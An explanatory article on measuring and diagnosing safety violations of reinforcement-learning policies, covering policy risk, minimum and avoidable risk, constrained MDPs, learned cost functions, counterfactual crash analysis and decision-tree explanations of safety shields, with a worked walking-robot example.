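# Diagnosing safety violations of learned policies with safety penalty measures

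## Costs, penalties and the risk of a policy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. A policy can collect plenty of reward and still do what its designers forbid. For example, a warehouse robot might deliver its parcels but clip a shelf on the way, or a walking robot might reach its target speed and then fall. A forbidden event or state is called a violation. Diagnosing violations means finding out which states lead to them, how likely they are from each state, and how much of the danger the policy itself adds. The tools for this are safety penalty measures. The term has no single standard definition, but here it means any number computed from a cost or penalty function that is used to score the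 safety of a state, or of a state and an action.

The mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state after taking a given action in a given state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these chances depend only on the current state and action. This assumption matters for diagnosis because, if the designers of the warehouse robot leave its speed out of the state, a robot creeping along two metres from the shelf gets the same risk score as one at that distance moving too fast to stop.

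A rollout is one run of the policy from a chosen starting state. Transitions can be random, so two rollouts from the same state may end differently, and claims about a policy therefore concern averages or probabilities over many rollouts. The agent is trained to maximise the expected value of the return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward twenty steps away is multiplied by about 0.36.

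### Cost, penalty and measure

A cost function assigns each state, or each state-action pair, a number for how unsafe it is at that moment, often 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses this binary form because people find it easier to provide than a graded cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) allows any number from 0 to 1. Defining a cost function does not by itself change the policy.

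A safety penalty changes the policy because the designers subtract it from the reward during training whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. Its size is hard to choose. VentureBeat (2019) quoted an example that accompanied OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks for testing safe learning. In the example, an agent earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the agent does best by completing its trips and paying the fines. OpenAI instead proposed fixing an acceptable collision rate at the start and adjusting the fine until the agent meets it.

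Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, also object that even if a large negative reward steers the agent away from dangerous states, it does not measure how likely the agent still is to reach them. For example, a policy that earns 50 in every run and crashes in one run out of ten, with a penalty of 100 per crash, has an expected return of 40. A policy that earns 40 in every run and never crashes has the same expected return.

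A measure is computed after training, with the policy frozen, such as the share of rollouts that end in a collision. The same cost function can supply both the penalty and the measure, but only if the costs are kept separate from the reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed this separation as the standard for research on safe learning.

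### The risk of a policy

Policy risk is the probability of a violation from a given state if the policy under study keeps acting. Geibel and Wysotzki define it for processes with error states, such as a chemical plant in which the pressure passes a safe limit, and they treat the run as over once the agent enters one. Write $V(s)$ for the risk of state $s$, and let $c(s)$ be 1 if $s$ is a violation and 0 otherwise. Then

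$$V(s) = c(s) + (1 - c(s))\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the policy's choice of action and over chance. If $s$ is a violation, the second term vanishes and the risk is 1. If it is not, the risk is the average of the risks of the states that may come next. A state that leads with probability 0.9 to a state of risk 0.02, and with probability 0.1 to a state of risk 0.5, has a risk of 0.068.

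The factor $1 - c(s)$ stops the count at the first violation. Without it, a robot that stays pressed against a wall for ten steps would add 10 to the total, and $V$ would be the expected number of violating steps. Researchers use that quantity too, and the term "policy risk" also covers expected future cost, so readers have to check which of the two a paper reports. *Assured RL* (2020) contains a variant that assigns damage to transitions instead of states. The risk of a state and action is then the expected damage on the first transition plus the average risk from the next state onward.

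Thananjeyan and colleagues put a discount factor in front of the expectation and score a state together with an action, which makes it possible to compare actions before the agent takes one. With a discount factor of 1, their score is the probability of a future violation. With a lower discount factor the score is smaller than that probability, so at 0.95 a collision certain to happen in twenty steps scores about 0.36. Discounted scores are therefore not violation probabilities, and they are not comparable between papers that use different discount factors.

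When there are few states and the transition probabilities are known, one can compute $V$ by setting it to 0 in every state, including violations, and applying the equation to all states repeatedly until the values converge. The starting values matter when there is no discount. If the robot parks forever in state $s$, the equation reduces to $V(s) = V(s)$, which any number satisfies, but starting from 0 gives the correct value. When the transition probabilities are unknown, one can estimate $V(s)$ by running many rollouts from $s$ and taking the fraction that end in a violation, or train a cost critic, a network that predicts policy risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues and *Learning to be Safe* (2020) both use this kind of critic.

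High policy risk does not yet convict the policy. A car that is already sliding on ice towards a barrier may be in danger whoever drives it. The comparison one needs is minimum risk, the risk under the safest policy possible from that state:

$$V_{\min}(s) = c(s) + (1 - c(s))\,\min_a \mathbb{E}[V_{\min}(s') \mid s, a].$$

The minimum is taken over actions $a$. The safest action is the one with the lowest risk over the whole future, which may not be the one that looks safest now. For example, braking hard can be harmless at first but leave the robot in the path of a forklift. Avoidable risk is the policy risk minus the minimum risk, and a better policy would remove it. If the minimum risk is 0, the state is feasible by some policy, which means that some policy can satisfy the safety constraint forever from that state. The state is feasible by the given policy only if the policy risk is also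 0.

Minimum risk is useful for comparing policies but is seldom the objective, because a robot that never leaves its charging dock may well achieve it without doing any useful work. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore maximise reward while keeping the risk below a threshold that the user chooses.

### A limit on total cost

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) builds such a threshold into the task. It adds a cost function and a limit $d$ to the MDP, and the agent must find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most $d$. Wachi and colleagues, who compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint, say this is one of the most popular. They attribute its appeal to the way costs add up over a run just as rewards do, so one can combine the two with a weight, the Lagrange multiplier, and train with familiar methods. The limit applies to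 an average over runs, so it does not guarantee that every run stays within $d$, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

An expected total also gives limited information about the probability of a violation. Wachi and colleagues state that, with a yes-or-no cost and no discounting, the probability of at least one violation is at most the expected number of violating steps, but it can be much lower. An average of two violating steps per run could come from two in every run, where the probability is 1, or from two hundred in one run out of a hundred, where it is 0.01.

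*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of humanoid and flying robots, applies the inequality. In a run of $T+1$ steps, each unsafe step has a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and each safe step has a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$. If the expected total cost is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, and so is the probability of any violation. A discount factor below 1 introduces a small error, which shrinks as the factor approaches 1. The converse is false, because a policy that violates very rarely but stays in violation for a long time when it does can exceed the cost limit even if its probability of a violation is well under $\delta$.

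Some applications need a stricter rule that keeps the cost below its limit at every step of every run. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives drug doses and minimum distances between vehicles as examples, and notes that this rule is much harder to satisfy than a limit on the total. One way to encode the rule is to send the agent, after any violation, into a heavily penalized failure state that it cannot leave.

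### What one total per episode hides

Benchmarks commonly report a trained policy's average reward and average total cost per episode. If a robot's average total cost is 20, it may incur all of that at one narrow doorway or a little everywhere in the building, and an engineer would respond differently to each case. To find the doorway, the engineer needs a score for each state and the state's visit frequency, which is the average number of times the policy reaches that state per episode.

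The total also doesn't show how the cost builds up. A robot that leans against a shelf for twenty steps scores 20, and so does a robot that brushes twenty shelves for one step each, even though the first cannot get free once it is stuck and the second drives too close to things. Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), a measure from 2024, distinguishes the two. It is the longest unbroken run of costly steps in an episode, averaged over episodes. The leaning robot scores 20 and the brushing robot 1. EMCC was designed to compare how safely algorithms explore during training, but it works equally well on a finished policy.

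EMCC has gaps too. Five long leans in an episode score no higher than one, and a robot that bounces against the shelf, with a contact-free step between hits, gets a low score for what is effectively one long accident. With a yes-or-no cost, EMCC also ignores how bad each step is. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that act on camera images and written instructions, gives the example of contact forces of 201 and 500 newtons, which both exceed a 200-newton ceiling and count equally in a violation rate. It therefore uses a severity index based on the worst violation in each run. Averaged over all runs, the index equals the probability of an unsafe run times the mean severity of the unsafe runs, so one can examine the two factors separately.

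*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by reporting four measures for a simulated patient whose blood lactate should stay below 4.0 mmol/L: the share of time below the threshold, the total time at or above it, the peak, and the area between the curve and the threshold. A patient who spends six hours at 5 mmol/L has the same excess area as one who spends a single hour at 10 mmol/L, 6 mmol·h/L, but the first is above the threshold for longer and the second has a higher peak. Deciding which patient fared worse requires a medical judgement.

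A policy can also get a low total by doing very little. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, draws attention to runs that stall early. A rule about how to set down a cup applies only after a robot has picked one up, so a robot that freezes at the start can't break it. The benchmark therefore reports coverage, which shows how much of the task the safety scores are based on. Testing the finished policy also doesn't show how much violation occurred during training. *CRAX* (2026) warns that two algorithms can end at the same reward and the same cost after very different amounts of violation, and it adds up the excess over the cost limit across the whole of training.

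### When the cost function is wrong

All these measures are computed from the cost function $c$, so errors in $c$ carry over to them. If $c$ marks harmless states as violations, policy risk rises in those states and in every state that leads to them. If $c$ misses a hazard, the risk map will not show it, even with more rollouts.

Rules can go wrong in this way whether a person or a language model writes them. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model wrote the cost function for a simulated robot that pushes a box among hazards and pillars. One draft marked 40% of the safe samples as unsafe. The researchers asked the model to bring this down to between 10% and 30%, and it loosened its distance thresholds. Some excess caution may be useful in training a policy, but it produces false alarms in a diagnosis.

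Where nobody can write the rule down, people can label examples and a network can learn the cost from the labels. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, do this with a method called RLSF. An evaluator watches a run, which the method cuts into segments, and marks a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. Working out which state was to blame is the hard part. RLSF gives every state in a segment the segment's own label and trains a classifier on the result. For an ideal classifier, the estimated probability that a state and action are safe is

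$$p(s,a) = \frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a) + d_b(s,a)},$$

where $d_g$ and $d_b$ are how often the pair turns up in segments marked safe and in segments marked unsafe. The learned cost is 1 wherever $p$ falls below one half.

The classifier can therefore err only by labeling safe states unsafe. A truly unsafe state never appears in a segment marked safe, so the classifier always labels it correctly. A safe state is mislabeled if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. For example, if a robot tends to crash at a blind corner, and the stretch of corridor just before it appears 70 times in unsafe segments and 30 times in safe ones, the learned cost counts that stretch as a violation. The total cost is then too high by exactly the (discounted) number of visits the policy makes to such states. Only segments of length one are guaranteed to remove the error, and they require a label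 for every step.

Overestimating the cost errs on the safe side in training, since a policy that meets the limit on the overestimated cost also meets it on the true one. But it makes diagnosis harder, because the estimate also assigns cost to the steps before a crash, and how far back it does so depends on which runs the evaluator saw. Chirra and colleagues found a slight overestimate in a task with one label per episode, and a close match to the true cost in a task with a label for every step.

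Later experiments support the theory only in part. In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) ran RLSF with a cost limit of 25. On the PointCircle1 task, its policies incurred an average cost of 1.6, compared with 21.5 for a method with access to the true costs, an expected excess of caution. But on CarCircle1, RLSF's average cost was 33.8, over the limit, and varied widely between training runs. The guarantee holds for an ideal classifier with enough data, and a trained network can fall short of that ideal.

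Low and Kumar address a harder version of the problem, in which each run or part of a run has one label, safe or unsafe, and the cost function and limit are unknown. Their method, TraCeS, estimates the probability that a run is safe and writes this estimate as a product of factors, one per step. Each factor is the estimated probability of safety up to and including that step, divided by the estimate up to the step before. A step with a factor of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, while one with a factor of 0.2 cuts it to a fifth.

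The factors correctly stay close to 1 through long stretches without any true cost. But the blame typically peaks where the accumulated cost reaches 25, and is highest in the five steps just after. This matches the labels, which switch from safe to unsafe at that point, but it is a poor guide to which steps are dangerous, since the costly step that breaks the limit may be no worse than the ones before it. The policies that TraCeS trained still kept within the limit on all twelve test tasks, so a learned cost can evidently be good enough to train on even if it peaks at the wrong moment.

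Other kinds of feedback can cause the opposite error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) deals with costs learned from comparisons, in which an evaluator sees two runs and picks the safer one. Comparisons determine the order of the runs much better than the absolute size of their costs, and the usual model for such data tends to underestimate those costs. A policy can then satisfy a limit on the expected learned cost while its true expected cost exceeds that limit.

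Chirra and colleagues, like Low and Kumar, took their labels from a script with access to the true cost function rather than from human evaluators. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) still takes its labels from the benchmark's own cost function, to study the algorithm without labelling errors. Real evaluators overlook things, and if they miss the same kind of collision often enough, unsafe states will appear mostly in segments marked safe, and RLSF will underestimate the cost as well.

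## A small example worked by hand

A walking robot starts at A. Whatever it does, it moves to a junction B with probability 0.9 or a patch of bad ground C with probability 0.1. At B it can take a detour, where the risk of a fall is 0.01, or a ledge L, where the risk is 0.2. At C the risk is 0.5. Nothing the robot does at L or C changes the risk there. A fall is the only violation, and it ends the run. A run can also end safely at the goal, which has a risk of 0, like the safe end states in Geibel and Wysotzki's definition. The learned policy takes the ledge, perhaps because the ledge is shorter and the reward favoured speed.

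The policy risk at B is 0.2, since the policy always goes on to the ledge. At the start it is

$$V(A) = 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.23.$$

The safest policy takes the detour, so the minimum risk is

$$V_{\min}(A) = 0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.059.$$

The avoidable risk is the difference, 0.171, or about three quarters of the policy risk. In a thousand runs the learned policy falls about 230 times and the safest policy about 59 times, 50 of them at C and 9 on the detour. The ledge accounts for 180 of the 230 falls, but only 171 are avoidable, because the detour would cause 9 falls of its own.

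### Four maps of one policy

These numbers give an engineer four maps of where the danger is, and each has its peak in a different place.

| State | Cost | Policy risk | Minimum risk | Visit frequency | Falls starting here, per run | Avoidable risk added here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start A | 0 | 0.23 | 0.059 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Junction B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.171 |
| Ledge L | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 |
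| Bad patch C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Fall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | – | – |

The raw cost marks only the fall, so it gives no warning and no hint of the cause.

Apart from the fall itself, policy risk is highest at C. This helps a monitor decide when to call a human operator, but it is a poor guide to retraining, because no action at C makes any difference and the robot gets there in only one run out of ten.

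Most falls start from L, which accounts for 0.18 of the 0.23. A railing along the ledge would prevent them, but training the robot to walk better there would not, because the risk on the ledge is 0.2 whatever the robot does.

All the avoidable risk comes from the choice at B. The robot reaches B with probability 0.9, and choosing the ledge over the detour there adds 0.19 to the risk, so the avoidable risk is 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.171. This map is the one to use for correcting the policy.

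To find the junction where the policy chooses badly, the last map has to score the action taken in each state. Subtracting minimum risk from policy risk in each row isn't enough, because it gives 0.19 at B but also 0.171 at A, where the robot has nothing to decide. This difference is the avoidable risk of a state, and it includes the risk from every bad choice the policy will make later, so in a long run all the states leading up to a bad junction score high.

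### The performance difference lemma

Let $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ be the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the safest policy from then on. The excess risk of the action is $Q_{\min}(s,a) - V_{\min}(s)$, which is zero for the safest action and positive for any worse one. At B, the ledge has an excess of $0.2 - 0.01 = 0.19$. For any number of states and decisions, the avoidable risk at the start $s_0$ is

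$$V(s_0) - V_{\min}(s_0) = \sum_s d(s)\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[Q_{\min}(s,a) - V_{\min}(s)\big].$$

Here $d(s)$ is the visit frequency of $s$ under the policy being diagnosed, the sum covers the states where a run has not yet ended, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ averages over the policy's choice of action. Each term is the avoidable risk that the policy adds in one state.

The two sides are equal because both give the average change in minimum risk over a run. In a run that goes from A to B to L and ends in a fall, the minimum risk starts at 0.059, drops to 0.01 at B because the robot was lucky to miss C, then rises to 0.2 on the ledge and 1 at the fall. Changes due to chance average zero over many runs. Leaving A, the minimum risk drops by 0.049 with probability 0.9 and rises by 0.441 with probability 0.1. Leaving L, it rises by 0.8 with probability 0.2 and drops by 0.2 with probability 0.8. The changes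 on leaving C also average zero. Only the step from B to L has a nonzero average. It always adds 0.19 and occurs in nine runs out of ten, so it contributes 0.171 per run on average. The total change over a run is the final value, 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, minus the initial 0.059. Its average is 0.23 − 0.059 = 0.171, which is the avoidable risk.

Researchers call this identity the performance difference lemma. The usual source, *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), proves it for discounted rewards and scales the visit frequencies to sum to 1, which puts a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in front. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* credits Kakade and Langford and a 2003 work by Kakade, but adds that the lemma was implicit in earlier analyses. Some of the earlier work came from control engineering. *A unified approach to Markov decision problems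 and performance sensitivity analysis* (Cao and Guo, 2004) extends results that Cao published from 1998 onwards and derives performance-difference formulas for discounted and average rewards. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) gives a short proof of the undiscounted version for runs of limited length, which fits the robot. The lemma applies to risk if a fall gets a reward of −1 and everything else gets 0.

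*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the proof as changing one policy into the other one step at a time and tracking the difference. It also suggests reading the lemma as a form of credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions were responsible for an outcome.

That reading needs some care, because the lemma holds for any two policies in either order, and the order affects where the blame goes. The example has only one decision, so it hides this. Suppose the robot could also step back from the ledge, which would leave it with a risk of 0.05, but the learned policy walks on. The policy risk and minimum risk at A stay at 0.23 and 0.059. The formula now splits the avoidable risk between two decisions:

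- Choosing the ledge at B adds $0.9 \times (0.05 - 0.01) = 0.036$.
- Walking on at L adds $0.9 \times (0.2 - 0.05) = 0.135$.

The other order, which *Beyond No Regret* uses, combines the visits of the safest policy with the risks of the learned one. The safest policy never visits the ledge, so the whole $0.9 \times (0.2 - 0.01) = 0.171$ is assigned to B. Both totals are correct. The first order assigns each decision the risk it adds if the robot behaves perfectly afterwards, while the second assigns it the risk that correcting it would remove if the robot otherwise carried on as it does now.

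Combining the learned policy's visits with its own risks is a mistake, but an easy one to make because rollouts of a single policy supply most of the data. The result is $0.9 \times 0.19$ at B plus $0.9 \times 0.15$ at L, or 0.306, which is more than the entire policy risk. This sum counts the same falls twice, because a robot that takes the detour no longer needs to step back from the ledge.

The mistake can also hide a fault. Kakade and Langford describe a "measure mismatch": a policy may seem to have little room for improvement in the states it visits but a great deal in the states an optimal policy would visit. Suppose the detour includes a footbridge that the learned policy has never practised crossing. If it took the detour and then kept choosing its own actions, it would fall with probability 0.3. The ledge is then the right choice at B when judged by the learned policy's own risks,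 even though a policy that could cross the bridge would reduce the risk to 0.01.

### When the reference is not the safest policy

Testers can compute the minimum risk exactly only if they have a small enough model of the task. Otherwise, they compare the learned policy with a reference policy, such as a cautious controller or a second network trained only for safety. The lemma still applies, but it then decomposes the difference in risk between the learned policy and the reference, which may itself be poor.

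Suppose the reference takes the detour but follows it poorly, with a risk of 0.08. Its risk at A is $0.9 \times 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.122$, and the measured avoidable risk drops from 0.171 to 0.108. The test still identifies the junction as the fault, though a smaller one. If the reference's detour has a risk of 0.3, its risk at A is 0.32 and the measured avoidable risk is −0.09. The learned policy then looks safer than the reference, so the test misses the fault at the junction. The true avoidable risk is 0.171 in both cases.

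If the risks are exact, the measured gap can't exceed the true avoidable risk, because no reference can have a lower risk than the minimum. A positive gap therefore proves that a safer policy exists, but a gap of zero or less doesn't show whether one exists. Testers with several references can use the one with the lowest risk at the start.

The shares of individual states have no such guarantee. For example, in the version where the robot can step back from the ledge, a reference might walk the detour perfectly but also keep walking if it found itself on the ledge. Using this reference assigns all 0.171 to the junction, whose true share is 0.036, and none to the decision on the ledge.

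An experiment with simulated cars suggests how much the reference can matter. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) tested a rule-based driving program at an intersection where learned policies drove the other cars. After each collision, they rewound the simulation by two seconds and replaced the program with a substitute. The first substitute was the same program with different settings, and they searched 100 combinations. If none avoided the crash, they used a second substitute, which sampled 30 actions at every step and picked the one with the lowest estimated chance of a collision. The estimate assumed random driving afterwards.

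In the scene where an oncoming car turns across the program's path, the program crashed 153 times in 15,000 tests against the more varied set of drivers. Judging by the first substitute alone, 78 of those crashes looked unavoidable, but the second substitute avoided 63 of them, leaving 15. In a scene with crossing traffic, the second substitute reduced the number of apparently unavoidable crashes from 133 to 80, out of 235 crashes in total. Some of the remaining crashes do look unavoidable, because another car had left its course and driven straight at the car under test. But the second substitute was not the safest possible driver either, so 15 and 80 are upper limits on the number of crashes that no driver could have avoided starting two seconds before the crash.

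The length of the two-second rewind also affects the result. Nishiyama and colleagues chose it based on human reaction time and to avoid changing too much of the run. Any mistake the program made before that point counts as part of the situation. In the robot example, rewinding a fall by one step puts the robot back on the ledge, where every policy has a risk of 0.2, so the fall looks like bad luck. The decision that caused the fall is two steps back.

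The test also defined "avoidable" loosely, because the search could pick different settings for each crash after the fact. In one crash, the program hit a car that had stopped suddenly while turning, and a wider field of attention should have prevented it. Nishiyama and colleagues note that this change could affect how the program drives elsewhere. So although new settings avoided 75 crashes, any one choice of settings would not necessarily prevent them all.

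### Which policies count as possible

Even the exact minimum risk depends on which policies the comparison allows. If the robot's job rules out the detour, say because it takes too long, the minimum risk at A is 0.23 and none of the risk is avoidable. If the robot could refuse to leave A, the minimum would be 0 and all of the risk would be avoidable.

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) deals with this in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian. It excludes policies that stop the car when there is no pedestrian within 15 metres, so a car that stays parked can't be the standard for comparison. It finds the lowest and highest collision probabilities the remaining policies can achieve in each state. The difference between them is the scope of agency, which is how much the choice of policy can affect the collision probability in that state. *Towards Responsible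 AI* (2025) gives the general definitions, with the minimum and maximum taken over all policies or over a chosen subset.

The maximum helps put a policy's risk in context. On one simulated run, the car scored 0.73 on a scale from the safest allowed policy to the most dangerous one. That is a high score, but the scope of agency was only 0.18. In the robot example, the learned policy scores 1 at B because the ledge is the worst option there, and the scope is 0.19. At C the scope is zero, so the policy's score has no meaning.

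Regulators also need a reference, and they chose a competent human driver. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers the approval of automated driving systems. The European Commission's research centre explains in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* that the regulation supplies two driver models to separate preventable motorway crashes from unpreventable ones. The automated system must avoid the preventable crashes and can only reduce the severity of the others.

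However, *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) objects that nobody had checked these models against how people behave in real emergencies. In simulations of near-crashes in which another car cut in, one of the models generally responded later than human drivers and the other substantially earlier. A model that brakes too late makes crashes that a careful person would have prevented look unavoidable, while one that brakes too early makes the system look at fault for crashes that a careful person would also have had. An inaccurate human standard can therefore make the policy look better or worse than it is, whereas when the standard is the true minimum, a flawed reference can only make the policy look better.

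### What a hundred rollouts can show

So far the probabilities have been known exactly. A tester who has to estimate them might start with 100 rollouts of the learned policy from A. These produce about 23 falls, and the standard error of the estimated policy risk is about 0.04, which is good enough for most purposes. The rollouts visit the ledge about 90 times, and the estimate there has a similar standard error.

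C gets only about 10 visits, so its standard error is about 0.16, and its estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. With exactly ten visits, the estimate is 0.2 or lower about one time in twenty, which makes C look no worse than the ledge. The rollouts give the least precise estimate for the state with the highest policy risk, and this will often happen when a policy has learned to avoid danger.

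These rollouts provide no information about the detour, since the learned policy never takes it. To estimate the minimum risk at B, the tester has to force the robot onto the detour or test a policy that chooses it. Suppose such a policy also gets 90 visits to B. The probability that none of them ends in a fall is $0.99^{90}$, or 40 percent. If none does, the estimated risk is 0, and a careless tester would call B feasible under that policy. But 90 visits without a fall are compatible with a risk of up to about 3 percent (the 95 percent confidence limit). The tester needs 299 visits to B, or about 332 rollouts from A, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall on the detour.

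An estimate of 0 for the detour changes the excess risk of the ledge from 0.19 to 0.2, which doesn't affect the diagnosis of the junction. But the error matters a lot if somebody wants to certify the detour as safe.

Where the simulator allows it, the obvious remedy is to start the rollouts in the state of interest. Kakade and Langford's algorithm relies on this ability, which they call a restart distribution, because it provides information about states the agent would rarely reach by itself. A hundred rollouts started at C reduce the standard error of its estimate to 0.05. For risks far below 1 percent, even this is too slow, so testers use methods such as importance sampling, which makes failures more frequent and then corrects the estimate for that change.

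Noise can also make a state appear to have avoidable risk when it has none. Suppose the robot has two possible actions at C, both with a risk of 0.5, and the tester tries each of them ten times. The lower of the two observed fractions will average about 0.41. A tester who takes it as the minimum risk will therefore find about 0.09 of avoidable risk on average, and this error grows with the number of actions. A poor reference causes the opposite error. The tester can remove the error from noise by choosing the action using one set of rollouts and estimating its risk from a fresh set.

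Chance also complicates the rewinding test. Nishiyama and colleagues could rely on a single rerun because everything in their simulator was deterministic. Here, if the robot falls from the ledge and the tester puts it back there, it crosses safely four times out of five with the same policy. One safe rerun with a substitute is therefore very weak evidence that the fall was avoidable.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles this for agents built on language models, whose choices are partly random. Its software restarts a failed run from a chosen step many times and reports the spread of outcomes with confidence intervals. The tester can force a different action at that step, replace the result that a tool returned, edit the history or swap in another model. For a baseline, the tester changes nothing and lets the same model choose again, which shows how much the outcome varies without a change.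 For the robot, 50 reruns from B with the ledge would give about ten falls, and 50 with the detour would usually give none or one. Those reruns are enough to identify the ledge as the bad choice, but far too few to measure the risk of the detour.

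## Turning a risk map into readable rules

The robot example has only a handful of states, so an engineer can read their risks off a table. Most tasks have far too many states for that. For one simulated three-lane highway, the table of acceptable actions in each state has 232,216 entries. A decision tree can compress such a table into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car ahead is closer than 20 metres, that determine which actions are acceptable.

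*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) builds trees of this kind for a shield, a filter that blocks the riskiest actions at each step and lets the agent choose among the rest. The method needs a formal safety rule and a model of the task as an MDP with known transition probabilities. Without such a model, testers can fit trees to recorded runs, though the results are harder to interpret.

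### Sorting states by minimum risk

The shield uses the minimum risk but counts only violations within the next $h$ steps. For an action $a$ in state $s$, this is

$$Q_{\min}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{\min}(s',h-1),$$

where $P$ is the transition probability and $V_{\min}(s,h)$ is the lowest value of $Q_{\min}(s,a,h)$ over all actions. A violating state has a risk of 1 for every $h$. All other states have a risk of 0 at $h=0$.

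Value iteration computes these numbers one step at a time. In the robot example, we can treat the detour as a single state with a 0.01 chance of a fall on the next step. At $h=1$, the risk is 0.2 on the ledge, 0.5 on the bad patch C and 0 at the junction B, because no fall can happen within one step of B. A horizon this short makes the ledge look harmless from the junction. At $h=2$, the risk from B is 0.01 by the detour and 0.2 by the ledge, so its minimum risk is 0.01. The risk at the start A reaches its full value of 0.059 only at $h=3$.

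Rieder and colleagues then choose a threshold $\epsilon$ and sort the states into four categories:

- In a safe state, every action has a risk of at most $\epsilon$.
- In a critical state, some actions have a risk of at most $\epsilon$ and others exceed it.
- In a dangerous state, every action exceeds $\epsilon$, but no violation has happened yet.
- In an unsafe state, the violation has happened.

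The shield allows every action in a safe state and blocks actions whose risk is above the threshold in a critical state. In a dangerous state, it allows only the action with the lowest risk. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the robot's start is safe, the junction is critical, and the ledge and C are dangerous. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the start is also dangerous, since every action there has a risk of at least 0.059.

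The label "safe" covers one action followed by the safest possible behaviour, so it can mislead when a policy keeps taking small risks. Suppose a robot passes ten doorways and at each can either slow down at no risk or rush through with a 5 percent chance of a collision. With a threshold of 0.075, every doorway is a safe state, yet a policy that always rushes collides in about 40 percent of runs. A threshold of zero with no limit on the number of steps avoids this problem. The safe and critical states together are then exactly those that are feasible under some policy, and the shield never lets the agent leave them if the model is correct.

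### Three trees for one decision

Rieder and colleagues explain the shield at three levels. In their introductory example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator wants to know why the car is not allowed to keep its speed.

The first tree assigns the state to one of the four categories. Here the distance to the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres, so the state is critical. The tree has to classify every state in the model correctly. It uses simple comparisons, such as "speed below 25", and quantities that the user defines, such as the distance to the nearest hazard.

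The second tree covers only the states that reach the same leaf of the first tree, and it gives the permitted actions. The obstacle is less than 5 metres away, so the car may only brake. At a greater distance it could also have kept its speed.

The third is an execution tree, which shows what could happen after a blocked action. If the car keeps its speed, it moves to position 5 and then hits the obstacle within two steps even if it brakes. To build this tree, the software assumes that the agent takes the blocked action now and the safest action at every later step. It lists the runs that end in a violation, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds the threshold. It then merges the runs that begin the same way.

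In Frozen Lake, a standard test task, an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it and slips in an unintended direction 5 percent of the time. With a threshold of 0.075, the shield forbids a move north from one tile, and the execution tree for that move contains unsafe runs with a total probability of 0.08. The tree stops adding runs once their total passes the threshold, so 0.08 is only a lower limit on the move's risk. An action almost certain to end in a hole could have a tree with a similar total.

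### How small the trees are

Rieder and colleagues measured a tree's size by its number of nodes. Besides Frozen Lake, they used four highway tasks and two versions of TaxiNet, in which an aircraft has to stay close to the centreline while taxiing.

| Task | Entries in full table | One tree for the whole shield | First tree | Second tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
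| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| TaxiNet, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| TaxiNet, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the compression comes from using a tree rather than from splitting it into levels. On the largest task, a single tree reduces 232,216 entries to 555 nodes, and splitting it reduces the part an operator sees to about a hundred nodes. On the smallest task, splitting gains nothing. Some of the split trees are also large, which the averages don't show. With two lanes and variable speed, one second-level tree has 81 nodes, compared with 113 in the single tree. Size matters most to someone checking the whole shield, because an operator asking about one state follows only one path through each tree.

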